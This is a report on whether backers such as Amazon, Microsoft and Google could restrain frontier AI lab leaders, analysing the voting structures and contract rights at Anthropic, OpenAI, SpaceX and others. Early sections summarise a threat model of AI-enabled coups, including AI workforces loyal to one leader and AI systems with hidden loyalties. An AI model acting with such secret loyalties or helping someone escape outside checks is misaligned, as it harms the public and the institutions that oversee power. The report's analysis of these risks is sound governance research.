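# Whether investors and cloud partners can restrain the leaders of frontier AI labs

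## Who backs the frontier AI labs, and what restraint would mean

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic in particular have relied on outside capital and computing power to grow. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, SoftBank, sovereign funds and venture investors have each supplied capital, computing power or both to at least one of the two. In this report, a "backer" is anyone who supplies a lab with either.

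If the chief executive of a frontier AI lab tried to use its AI to escape every outside check, meaning the courts, the government, competitors and the company's own shareholders, could Microsoft, Amazon or another backer prevent it? In most industries, a company's largest investor could put heavy pressure on the chief executive if it were also a main supplier. Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic and rents it computing power, but its shares carry no votes, so they give it no say in who runs the company. Whether Amazon has other leverage over Anthropic takes longer to answer.

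### What counts as a bid for dominance

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that someone could use AI to stage a coup even in an established democracy. They name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to do so. They are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

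The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on other people, since they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. Those people can refuse, leak or desert. A chief executive depends on others in the same way on a smaller scale, since engineers can resign and security staff can talk.

Davidson and his co-authors see three ways advanced AI could remove the restraint on a leader. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone, leaving nobody whose refusal would matter. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so an organisation might install a model without knowing whom it serves. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power step by step until a coup became possible. A lab's chief executive is well placed for all three, because the lab trains the models and decides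 who may use them and at what level of capability.

This threat model is based on what very capable systems would make possible, not on any observed attempt. Readers who doubt that AI will soon replace soldiers and officials have reason to give its later steps less weight. The argument is still useful for judging backers because it identifies what they would have to interrupt: the leader's exclusive control over the models and the machines that run them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt rules against misuse, audit for secret loyalties, and share systems with several stakeholders, and that governments increase oversight and buy critical systems from several providers. Investors and cloud companies are the next groups to consider.

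A bid for dominance is an attempt by a lab's leader to use AI to gain power that courts, governments, rivals and owners can no longer check. The term covers slightly more than coups, since a leader might come to ignore the government without replacing it. It excludes the slow build-up of wealth and influence that nobody plans, which may be just as dangerous but involves no single decision for a backer to block.

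People who complain about power-hungry chief executives tend to lump together mild and serious conduct. The mildest is ordinary commercial ambition, such as spending ahead of revenue, undercutting competitors and wanting to dominate the market. Investors fund chief executives to do this, and courts, regulators and customers can still push back.

Escape from the company's own governance is more serious. The leader packs the board, hides from it what the models can do, or rewrites the charter so that nobody can dismiss them. The company is still subject to the state. Some of these steps can be lawful, and a founder may have arranged them before outside investors bought in, in which case the founder already faces few internal checks.

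The most extreme case is a seizure of state power. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes several routes. Plotters could subvert existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces (which he calls self-built hard power), or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them (autocratisation). Autocratisation needs a politician in office, so the lab's leader would probably be a supplier or an accomplice. Restraint looks especially hard in that case, because a backer who objected would face the government as well as the lab.

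A backer may resist one of these degrees and welcome another. Microsoft has good reason to welcome a lab it partly owns taking business from Google. Escape from governance could hurt or help backers. Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic elect a majority of its board, and many shareholders might be pleased if a chief executive escaped the trustees' control in order to earn more. Seizure of the state threatens the courts that every investor relies on to enforce its claims, though a backer might still hope to end up on the winning side.

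The degrees also look alike in their early stages. A lab that keeps its strongest model in-house may be protecting the public from hackers, saving scarce chips for its own research, or building up the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. An investor outside the lab would see the same thing in each case.

Restraint means an act by a backer that stops, delays or reverses a leader's decision, or removes the leader. Advice and complaints count only if the leader changes course because of them. A delay may matter a lot if it gives a court or a government time to act. A lever is a specific means of restraint: a vote, a contract right, or a refusal to provide money or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models).

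### How backers hold their stakes

Equity is ownership of part of a company, which gives the holder a claim on part of its value. The size of that claim is the holder's economic stake. Voting power is the share of votes the holder can cast, and it can differ greatly from the economic stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders together held about 1.7 billion shares on 30 September 2026, including some stock options, according to the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon holds about 1.9 billion shares but has no vote on general shareholder matters, while the founders control 50.1% of those votes.

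Share classes make this possible, because a company can issue several kinds of share with different rights. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, sets out Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with none, except where the law requires one. Both classes have the same economic rights. Class N goes mainly to what the company calls strategic business partners. A Class N share generally converts to Class A only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party, so any votes Amazon's shares gain will belong to the buyer.

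A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Amazon's Anthropic notes carry $6.2 billion of principal and convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 a share, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of Anthropic's final prospectus. Because the number of shares is fixed, the same claim was worth about $152.8 billion at Anthropic's public offering price of $83 a share. Only some of the notes converted at the listing. The rest remain debt, which will convert into shares over time or fall due in cash.

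Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against that purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock lower because of this. The legal form can help or hinder a backer, since directors can cite the public purpose to refuse a dangerous but profitable project or to refuse an investor. OpenAI's for-profit company has the same form and sits under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints its board.

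Compute contracts are the other tie between a lab and its backers. The lab rents chips and data-centre space for years ahead, often under a non-cancellable commitment to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. finanzen.net's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work this way. Asianet Newsable (2026), summarising the filing on the day of the listing, puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute. Such commitments bind the lab to its supplier, but other clauses determine how tightly the contract binds the supplier.

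A cloud partner is a backer that rents compute to a lab, and it usually has other ties to the lab too. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms carried 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that this reliance "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". That warning is about commercial rivalry and doesn't suggest that a partner would act in the public interest.

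### Who owns how much

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), which required disclosure, so its figures are recent and firm. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so its figures below come from what Microsoft, SoftBank and OpenAI announced at the time of each deal. They are older, and later fundraising will have diluted the percentages.

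| Lab | Backer | Economic stake and date | Sells compute to the lab, or competes with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27%, counting all convertible claims as shares (October 2025) | Both; also resells its models |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 11% (December 2025) | Helps finance data centres; no rival frontier model |
| OpenAI | Amazon and Nvidia | Promised $50bn and $30bn (February 2026) | Amazon does both; Nvidia makes the chips |
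| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% held; 23.6% if every note converted (19 November 2026, Cape Fear Advisors) | Both; also resells its models |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% (19 November 2026, Cape Fear Advisors) | Both; also resells its models |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | 0.91%, from its purchase at the listing alone (19 November 2026) | Makes chips |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | About 0.1%, from its purchase at the listing alone (19 November 2026) | Both; also resells its models |
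| SpaceX (xAI) | Public shareholders | Bought $75bn of shares at the listing (June 2026) | Neither; SpaceX runs its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | All of it; DeepMind is a division (November 2026) | Supplies its compute in-house |
| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | All of it between them (November 2026) | Neither; Meta builds data centres of its own |

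Press reports give different percentages for stakes in Anthropic, most of them correct for a particular date or way of counting. The amended filing of 17 November put Amazon at 14.7%, or 23.8% with every note converted, and Google at 13.7%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* uses these figures. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, and every existing holder's percentage fell. Google's fell further than Amazon's because Google had agreed to spend a fixed $10 billion at the listing, which bought fewer shares at $83 than it would have at the expected price. The table uses the final prospectus, which is slightly out of date because the underwriters took up their option on another 147 million shares, as Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reported. By simple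 division, that leaves Amazon at about 14.5% and Google at about 13.3%.

The 12% sometimes given for Amazon is a cap in the terms of its notes, which limits how many can convert at any moment. Amazon chose not to waive it. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports a similar cap of 14.99% for Google. Amazon already holds more than 12% of the shares outstanding, so its cap presumably applies to a broader count. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that including staff options, unconverted notes and other promised shares raises the total from 13.2 billion to about 18.1 billion. On that base, Amazon's present holding is about 10.7% and Google's about 9.8%, which may explain reports of "about 10%" for Google. The shares carry no vote while Amazon or Google holds them.

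The small entries for Nvidia and Microsoft are minimums. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, but finanzen.net notes that the prospectus does not show how many shares resulted. Nvidia's purchase at the listing may have fulfilled its 2025 promise, though Cape Fear Advisors, who draw that link, say it is their own inference. The stakes of venture and sovereign investors are even harder to determine. Anthropic's prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet as significant holders and leaves out most investors with less than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Citing earlier press reports, the same article puts the investment firm ICONIQ's stake at about $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' at more than $14 billion, and says that GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, has invested more than $4.5 billion. Each of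 these amounts is less than 2% of the roughly $1.1 trillion that Anthropic was worth at its offer price.

Amazon and Microsoft each back both OpenAI and Anthropic, while also building their own AI models. A backer with money in two rival labs loses less if one does badly, which might make it more willing to act against a lab's leader. These competing interests also give the lab reason to suspect that any intervention is motivated by competition.

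Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, supplies its computers, and employs its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so overruling him is an ordinary management decision. The person who might need restraining is whoever controls Alphabet. Meta and SpaceX also have no cloud partner that holds a large stake in the lab and could threaten to withdraw. Meta's outside owners are mostly people who bought shares on a stock exchange, while much of SpaceX still belongs to private investors and employees who got their shares before the June 2026 listing.

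An assessment of any of these labs has to start with whether a backer, or a group of them, has enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, because that is the most complete restraint. If none does, a contract may still let one of them forbid a particular step. Failing that, a cloud partner may be able to cut off the lab's computing power, but the lab might move its work elsewhere before the loss did much harm. Backers could also refuse to provide new money, though it is unclear whether that would restrain a company like Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion in November 2026. None of these powers helps backers who learn too late what a leader is attempting, so it also matters what they can see and how quickly they could agree on what they were seeing. Even if they found out in time and had the means to stop a leader who was making them rich, they might not want to.

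## Who has the votes to remove a chief executive

A chief executive is an employee, and in most companies the board of directors can dismiss them by majority vote. Shareholders don't usually vote on the dismissal themselves. They elect the directors and can try to replace any who refuse to act.

Who can remove the head of a lab depends on who appoints and removes each director, and on whether the board can dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. The board usually can, but a company's charter (the founding document that sets the rights of each class of share) may reserve the decision for someone else. A leader with enough votes may also be able to block a charter amendment or push one through.

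A willing board can remove a chief executive quickly. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without a shareholder vote. If the board is unwilling, shareholders may need months because they have to replace the directors first, and a leader who was using AI to escape control could make a lot of progress in that time.

### The founders' votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, sets out five classes of share. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

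| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
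| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes the Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, explains that the charter recalculates the share's votes for each ballot to maintain the 50.1%, so Anthropic can issue more Class A stock without diluting it.

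This power depends little on the founders' wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. Each owned about 3.2% of that class after the listing, according to Financial Express. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so each founder's holding carries about 1.6% of the total (0.032 × 49.9%), and the seven holdings together carry about 11.2%. If the founders vote together, they have about 61.3%, which leaves 38.7% for all other Class A shareholders combined.

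Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If four founders wanted to keep a director and the other three sided with every outside shareholder, the four would have the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote plus 6.4% from their own shares. They would win 56.5% to 43.5%.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't control the shareholder vote alone. He needs the votes of three other founders, or two more if his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, votes with him. Four of the other founders could also vote him off the board. Investors who wanted him off the board would do better to persuade four of his co-founders than to buy shares.

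Public shareholders get real power only when the founders can't reach the required majority. Founder LLC then generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. If 60% of Class A votes favour a motion, for example, the Class F share contributes 60% of its 50.1%, Class A contributes 60% of its 49.9%, and the motion gets 60% overall, as if the founders' share didn't exist. Seven founders who all vote yes or no can't tie, so a deadlock can occur only if someone abstains, a founder has left, or the LLC requires more than a simple majority for that decision.

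Amazon and Google have no vote on removal. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on a charter amendment that would damage the rights of their shares, but this protects their investment and doesn't help them dismiss anyone. Selling their shares wouldn't shift control either. The buyer would get votes, but Class A as a whole would still have 49.9% of the total, spread over more shares.

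Outside investors have lost some formal influence through the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from early October, described the board at that time. Holders of voting preferred shares, a class for investors, elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. Common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and the trust had the other four seats. Under the October filing, the general vote decides every seat outside the trust's majority, and the founders can carry that vote, so investors can no longer fill a seat over the founders' objection.

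### The trust's power over Anthropic's board

Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust can change a majority of Anthropic's board without the founders' votes. At the time of the filing, four of its five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and backers have no vote in choosing them.

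The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up the board's majority, and under the usual rule a board majority appoints and removes officers. If the trustees concluded that Amodei was hiding what Anthropic's models could do, and the directors they had elected agreed, those directors could dismiss him. If the directors disagreed, the trustees would have to replace them and wait for the new directors to act. Amodei would probably remain a director after being dismissed as chief executive, because the general vote decides his seat. Whether he would also keep his vote in Founder LLC depends on how the prospectus defines a continuing founder.

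The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October, one of its four seats was vacant, leaving three trust directors and three others, and the charter then let the chief executive break ties. If the other three had supported Amodei, and if he had been allowed to break a tie over his own dismissal, the trust's directors would have failed to remove him. The trustees could have solved this by filling the seat. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before listing, so the tie-breaking rule may no longer apply, but vacancies will recur.

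The chief executive's family also has a formal role in choosing directors. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Such a committee usually proposes candidates for the board. It can't override the trust's choice of Class T directors, though trustees who know few suitable people may rely on its suggestions.

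Accounts differ on whether the trust can do more than choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Libnanews says it appoints directors and gives advice but has no part in setting strategy. Both could be right if Bilanz means that the directors the trust appoints can vote a proposal down. A direct veto would be much stronger, because the trustees could block a decision without having to persuade or replace the directors.

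After OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, some of Anthropic's investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Under the formal rules in late 2026, that assurance would be too strong, because directors elected by the trust can outvote the rest of a full board. But OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, while Anthropic's must weigh those profits against the company's public purpose. An Anthropic shareholder could therefore complain that the directors had given profits too little weight.

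### Who can overrule the trust, and when the founders lose control

A check on the chief executive is weaker if his allies can abolish it. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and it called these provisions a failsafe. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 contained no such override. It allowed the trust's special shares to be converted into ordinary ones only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several share classes. loops inferred that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

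After a close reading of the filing, the commentator thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this account, Class E gives employees their votes for this purpose. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and the class disappears when the founders' share does.

The cover of the filing is consistent with this reading but doesn't confirm it. It limits Class E to "certain limited matters" without listing them, and it says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The size of the required majority also matters. A popular chief executive could fairly easily win a bare majority of employee votes, whereas a large supermajority requirement would let a determined minority of staff protect the trust.

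If thezvi is right, the trust is weakest against a leader whom colleagues admire. A chief executive with the support of most founders and enough of the staff could override the trustees' objections. Employees could also check him by refusing their support if they feared what he was doing. Investors would have no say in either case. Amazon, for example, could not vote to save the trust or to abolish it.

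The founders' control has no expiry date, but certain events can end it. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews. That is about a year and a half after the departure that brings the number below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the founders' control.

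After that, the Class A shareholders would decide all general matters and fill the board seats outside the trust's majority. Replacing those directors would still take time. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers. The trust would keep its seats as long as it kept its Class T share. Amazon and Google would still have no votes, because the founders' departure would not convert Class N shares into Class A shares.

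Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus had no founders' share and left control with the trust. A later draft introduced the founders' share as Class F, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a deal lawyer who compared all seven drafts. Investors who bought at the listing knew about the founders' share beforehand, which makes it harder for them to challenge in court. Founders who try to add such control after going public take a bigger legal risk. The Legal 500 cites Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders ended up in a Delaware court over an attempt to do so seven years after its listing.

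### SpaceX and Elon Musk

SpaceX has given its chief executive far more protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (20 May 2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. The classes vote together on most matters, but Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board.

Elon Musk is the company's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. As long as he holds most of the Class B votes, he chooses a majority of the board, and as long as he also holds most of the combined votes, he chooses the rest. Reports put his share of the combined votes between 82.4% and 85%. The May filing left the figure blank because it depended on the size and price of the offering. Selling new Class A shares to the public lowers his percentage, so the lower figure fits the period after the June listing and the higher one the period before. At either level, he could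 easily outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Many founders have a majority of the votes, but Musk has further protection at SpaceX because only Class B shareholders can remove him. In an ordinary company with a controlling shareholder, the directors can still dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholder has to replace them to reverse the decision. Even if the dismissal didn't last, someone else would be in charge for a few days, and a court or a government would know that something was wrong. SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk, even briefly, without his agreement. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance specialist at Harvard Law School, has called the removal clause uncommon.

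Shareholders who can't win a vote sometimes go to court. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, often because its directors won't sue one of their own. SpaceX allows this only for shareholders with at least 3% of its stock. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, changed its law in 2025 to let listed companies set a minimum of up to 3%. If SpaceX were worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion, so a pension fund with $1 billion of stock would need to join with shareholders holding another $29 billion before it could sue.

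SpaceX also requires shareholders to take disputes to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a judge. A lawsuit rarely removes a chief executive, but it can force a company to hand over documents, and open court proceedings let other investors, journalists and officials see some of them. Arbitration is usually held in private, so shareholders who have no power to dismiss Musk also have fewer ways to find out whether he should be dismissed.

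SpaceX's investors therefore have almost no power to restrain Musk by voting, unless ownership of the Class B shares changes, for instance because he sells most of them. He controls xAI as any owner controls a division, and can replace whoever runs it.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI has no equivalent of Musk's Class B shares or Anthropic's founder share. In October 2025 it completed a reorganisation of its ownership that turned its for-profit arm into the present company, OpenAI Group. The OpenAI Foundation then held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

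The Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI Group, but its power over the board comes from special rights. When OpenAI announced the new structure, it said that the Foundation has the right to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Microsoft, which has a slightly larger stake, can't appoint directors, and neither can SoftBank, Amazon or Nvidia. Microsoft also has no seat on the board, and in 2024 it gave up the non-voting observer seat it had obtained after Altman's dismissal and return.

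OpenAI's announcement mentioned no right for the other shareholders to remove directors. If the charter contains one, it could matter a good deal, depending on the voting threshold. Suppose removal required two-thirds of the shares held outside the Foundation, with one vote per share. In October 2025 Microsoft held 27% of the company, which was about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation (74% of the company). On those figures, removal would require the votes of Microsoft and the holders of roughly half the remaining shares. Later fundraising has changed these proportions. Even after a successful vote, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

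The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, as the boards of many nonprofits do. Most of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the recapitalisation took effect, and Altman was a member of both. This overlap weakens the Foundation as a separate check, because directors who had decided to keep Altman as chief executive would be unlikely to remove themselves from the company's board for that decision.

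The attorneys general of Delaware and California dealt with part of this problem. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its base in California, so both officials had authority over its charitable assets and could have fought the reorganisation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions for not objecting:

- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, along with the power to remove them.
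- On safety and security questions those directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can demand precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
- Within a year the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell her office in advance about significant changes to its governance.

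Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, reached a similar agreement with OpenAI. Neither official can dismiss Altman, but both can go to court if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose. Delaware also gets advance notice, so it can object before OpenAI changes the rules. The two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board can raise concerns but can't outvote the rest.

Altman is, on paper, the easiest to dismiss of the chief executives of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI. A majority of one board can remove him without any outside shareholder's agreement, and he has no special class of shares to block them. OpenAI's earlier board, on which Microsoft had no vote, had the same formal power and used it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back within days after staff revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors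 who had removed him left.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta resembles Musk's, but he holds it through a more common arrangement, Class B shares that carry ten votes each. In 2025 they gave him about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the company. The board can dismiss him in principle, but he can replace any director who tries. The Legal 500 reported that a shareholder challenge to a recapitalisation meant to preserve his control reached Delaware's Court of Chancery in autumn 2026. Outside shareholders couldn't vote down such a change without his support, but a judge may be able to strike it down.

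Demis Hassabis has no such protection at Google DeepMind, since Alphabet's management can replace him like the head of any other division. Control therefore depends on the shareholder votes at Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half through their own ten-vote shares. If Page and Brin supported a bid for dominance, Alphabet's outside shareholders would have no more power to stop it by voting than Meta's would.

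### Whether leaders should answer to investors

Labs defend these arrangements by pointing out that caution can be expensive. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable projects. Shareholders with the votes to replace the board might not tolerate that. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars. A chief executive who feared dismissal over one bad quarter would have reason to release a model before its safety tests were complete.

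Votes that anyone can buy are also a security risk, because a state or a rival tycoon could acquire enough ordinary shares to take over a lab and its models, which would be a route to dominance. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors its structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or tender offer (a bid to buy shares directly from their holders), or to vote out directors. Such rules keep out hostile buyers, but also pension funds with legitimate complaints.

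Founder control is now common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This gap doesn't prove that insulation helps, because strong companies may be better able to demand such terms. It also measures only returns, and a chief executive could make shareholders rich while escaping every other form of control.

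The case against insulating leaders from shareholder votes is that it protects them whatever they are doing. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, gives Meta as a warning. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised them at annual meetings. Some shareholders had noticed the danger early, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore them. Ordinary voting rights might not have changed Meta's conduct, however, since many investors were content with its profits.

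A lab can insulate itself from investors and still be able to dismiss its leader. Anthropic has taken votes away from its largest investors and let trustees with no financial stake choose most of the board. SpaceX has also taken influence away from outside shareholders, but it lets Musk decide whether he is removed. Anthropic's arrangement is clearly safer against a leader's bid for dominance, provided that the trustees learn what is going on, are willing to act against a successful chief executive, and can't be overruled by his supporters first. thezvi judges that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That criticism is fair if the trust's main job is to assess whether a model is dangerous, but trustees such as a former central banker and the head of a national security think tank may be quite well qualified to recognise a person who is trying to escape control.

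## What a backer can block by contract

Amazon has no say in who runs Anthropic, but a company in its position can bargain for rights over specific actions by a lab. Backers negotiate these rights when they invest or agree to supply compute, since that is when the lab most needs something from them. None of these rights lets a backer dismiss a chief executive. At most, they make it a breach of contract for the lab to take a specified step without the backer's agreement, so a leader who wants to escape control can look for steps the contract doesn't cover.

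### What each right can reach

A consent right bars a company from taking a named step unless the holder agrees. Investors commonly ask for one over a sale of the company, the issue of shares that rank ahead of theirs, or a change to the rights of their own shares. If a backer has a consent right over mergers and the lab tries to merge with a rival without its agreement, the backer can ask a court to stop the merger or award damages. It may not need to, because the rival's lawyers would probably refuse to complete a deal that a court might undo. Microsoft gave this kind of consent to OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025.

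Consent rights are therefore useful for blocking deals, where someone outside the lab has reason to check the paperwork. They do much less to restrain what the lab can do alone. A lab needs no signature from a bank or a buyer to train a model, keep it from customers or give one executive sole command of it, and an investor's usual list of protected matters doesn't include these acts.

A consultation right requires the lab to hear the backer's views before it decides. Amazon obtained one at Anthropic, according to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* from a 2024 inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Amazon could also advise Anthropic on significant business issues. Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a set time.

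Anthropic's managers can listen to Amazon and proceed anyway. Amazon gets a warning and perhaps a few days, but only if the managers treat the matter as a significant business issue and raise it. A leader with something to hide would avoid doing so. The counteroffer right applies only to a change of control, and it is hard to see how one could happen without the founders' support now that they control the general vote.

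An exclusivity clause might require the lab to rent all its compute from one partner, or to sell its models only through that partner's cloud. A leader who wants a second source of chips then needs a waiver, and the partner can refuse or ask for something in return. But the clause doesn't restrict what the lab does with the chips it already has.

A right of first refusal is milder. It requires a lab that wants more compute to offer the business to the holder first. If the holder declines, the lab can buy from another supplier, so it can get its compute either way. A cloud partner worried about a lab's leader could use this right to remain the supplier, but not to keep the lab short of compute.

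A licence lets the backer use the lab's technology but doesn't forbid the lab to do anything. Licences matter because OpenAI's leader doesn't have exclusive control of any model that Microsoft can also run. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

A licence helps a backer only if the lab delivers the models it covers. Microsoft can't run a model without its weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and a lab that wanted to hide a new model could withhold them. A licence also gives a second company access to powerful models, which its own chief executive might misuse.

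All these rights work only if a court enforces them or the lab wants to avoid a lawsuit. They are therefore most useful early in a bid for dominance, while the leader still needs to do business with people who care whether the lab keeps its promises.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024, the commission sent the five companies orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions about their business even if it has no enforcement case in mind. It received information from them until September. When the report appeared, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic,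 and Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI.

FTC staff could read internal documents, which are good evidence of what a contract means in practice because executives wrote them for colleagues. But the FTC had to protect trade secrets, so the study often says that "at least one" partnership contains a right without naming the companies. Staff also said they were not offering a legal or economic analysis of the partnerships.

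The rights closest to control were modest. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with the lab or advise it, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff found that these rights varied in how much partners had used them and how much they could affect a lab's daily operations.

The terms on exclusivity were tighter. Several partnerships limited what a lab could share with other cloud companies. Some required parity, meaning the cloud partner had to get the same models on the same terms as the lab's other sales channels. In at least one case, the lab effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before it appeared on the partner's cloud. One cloud company said it had sought parity on release dates, features, pricing, sales commissions and marketing, all of which a lab could satisfy by releasing nothing.

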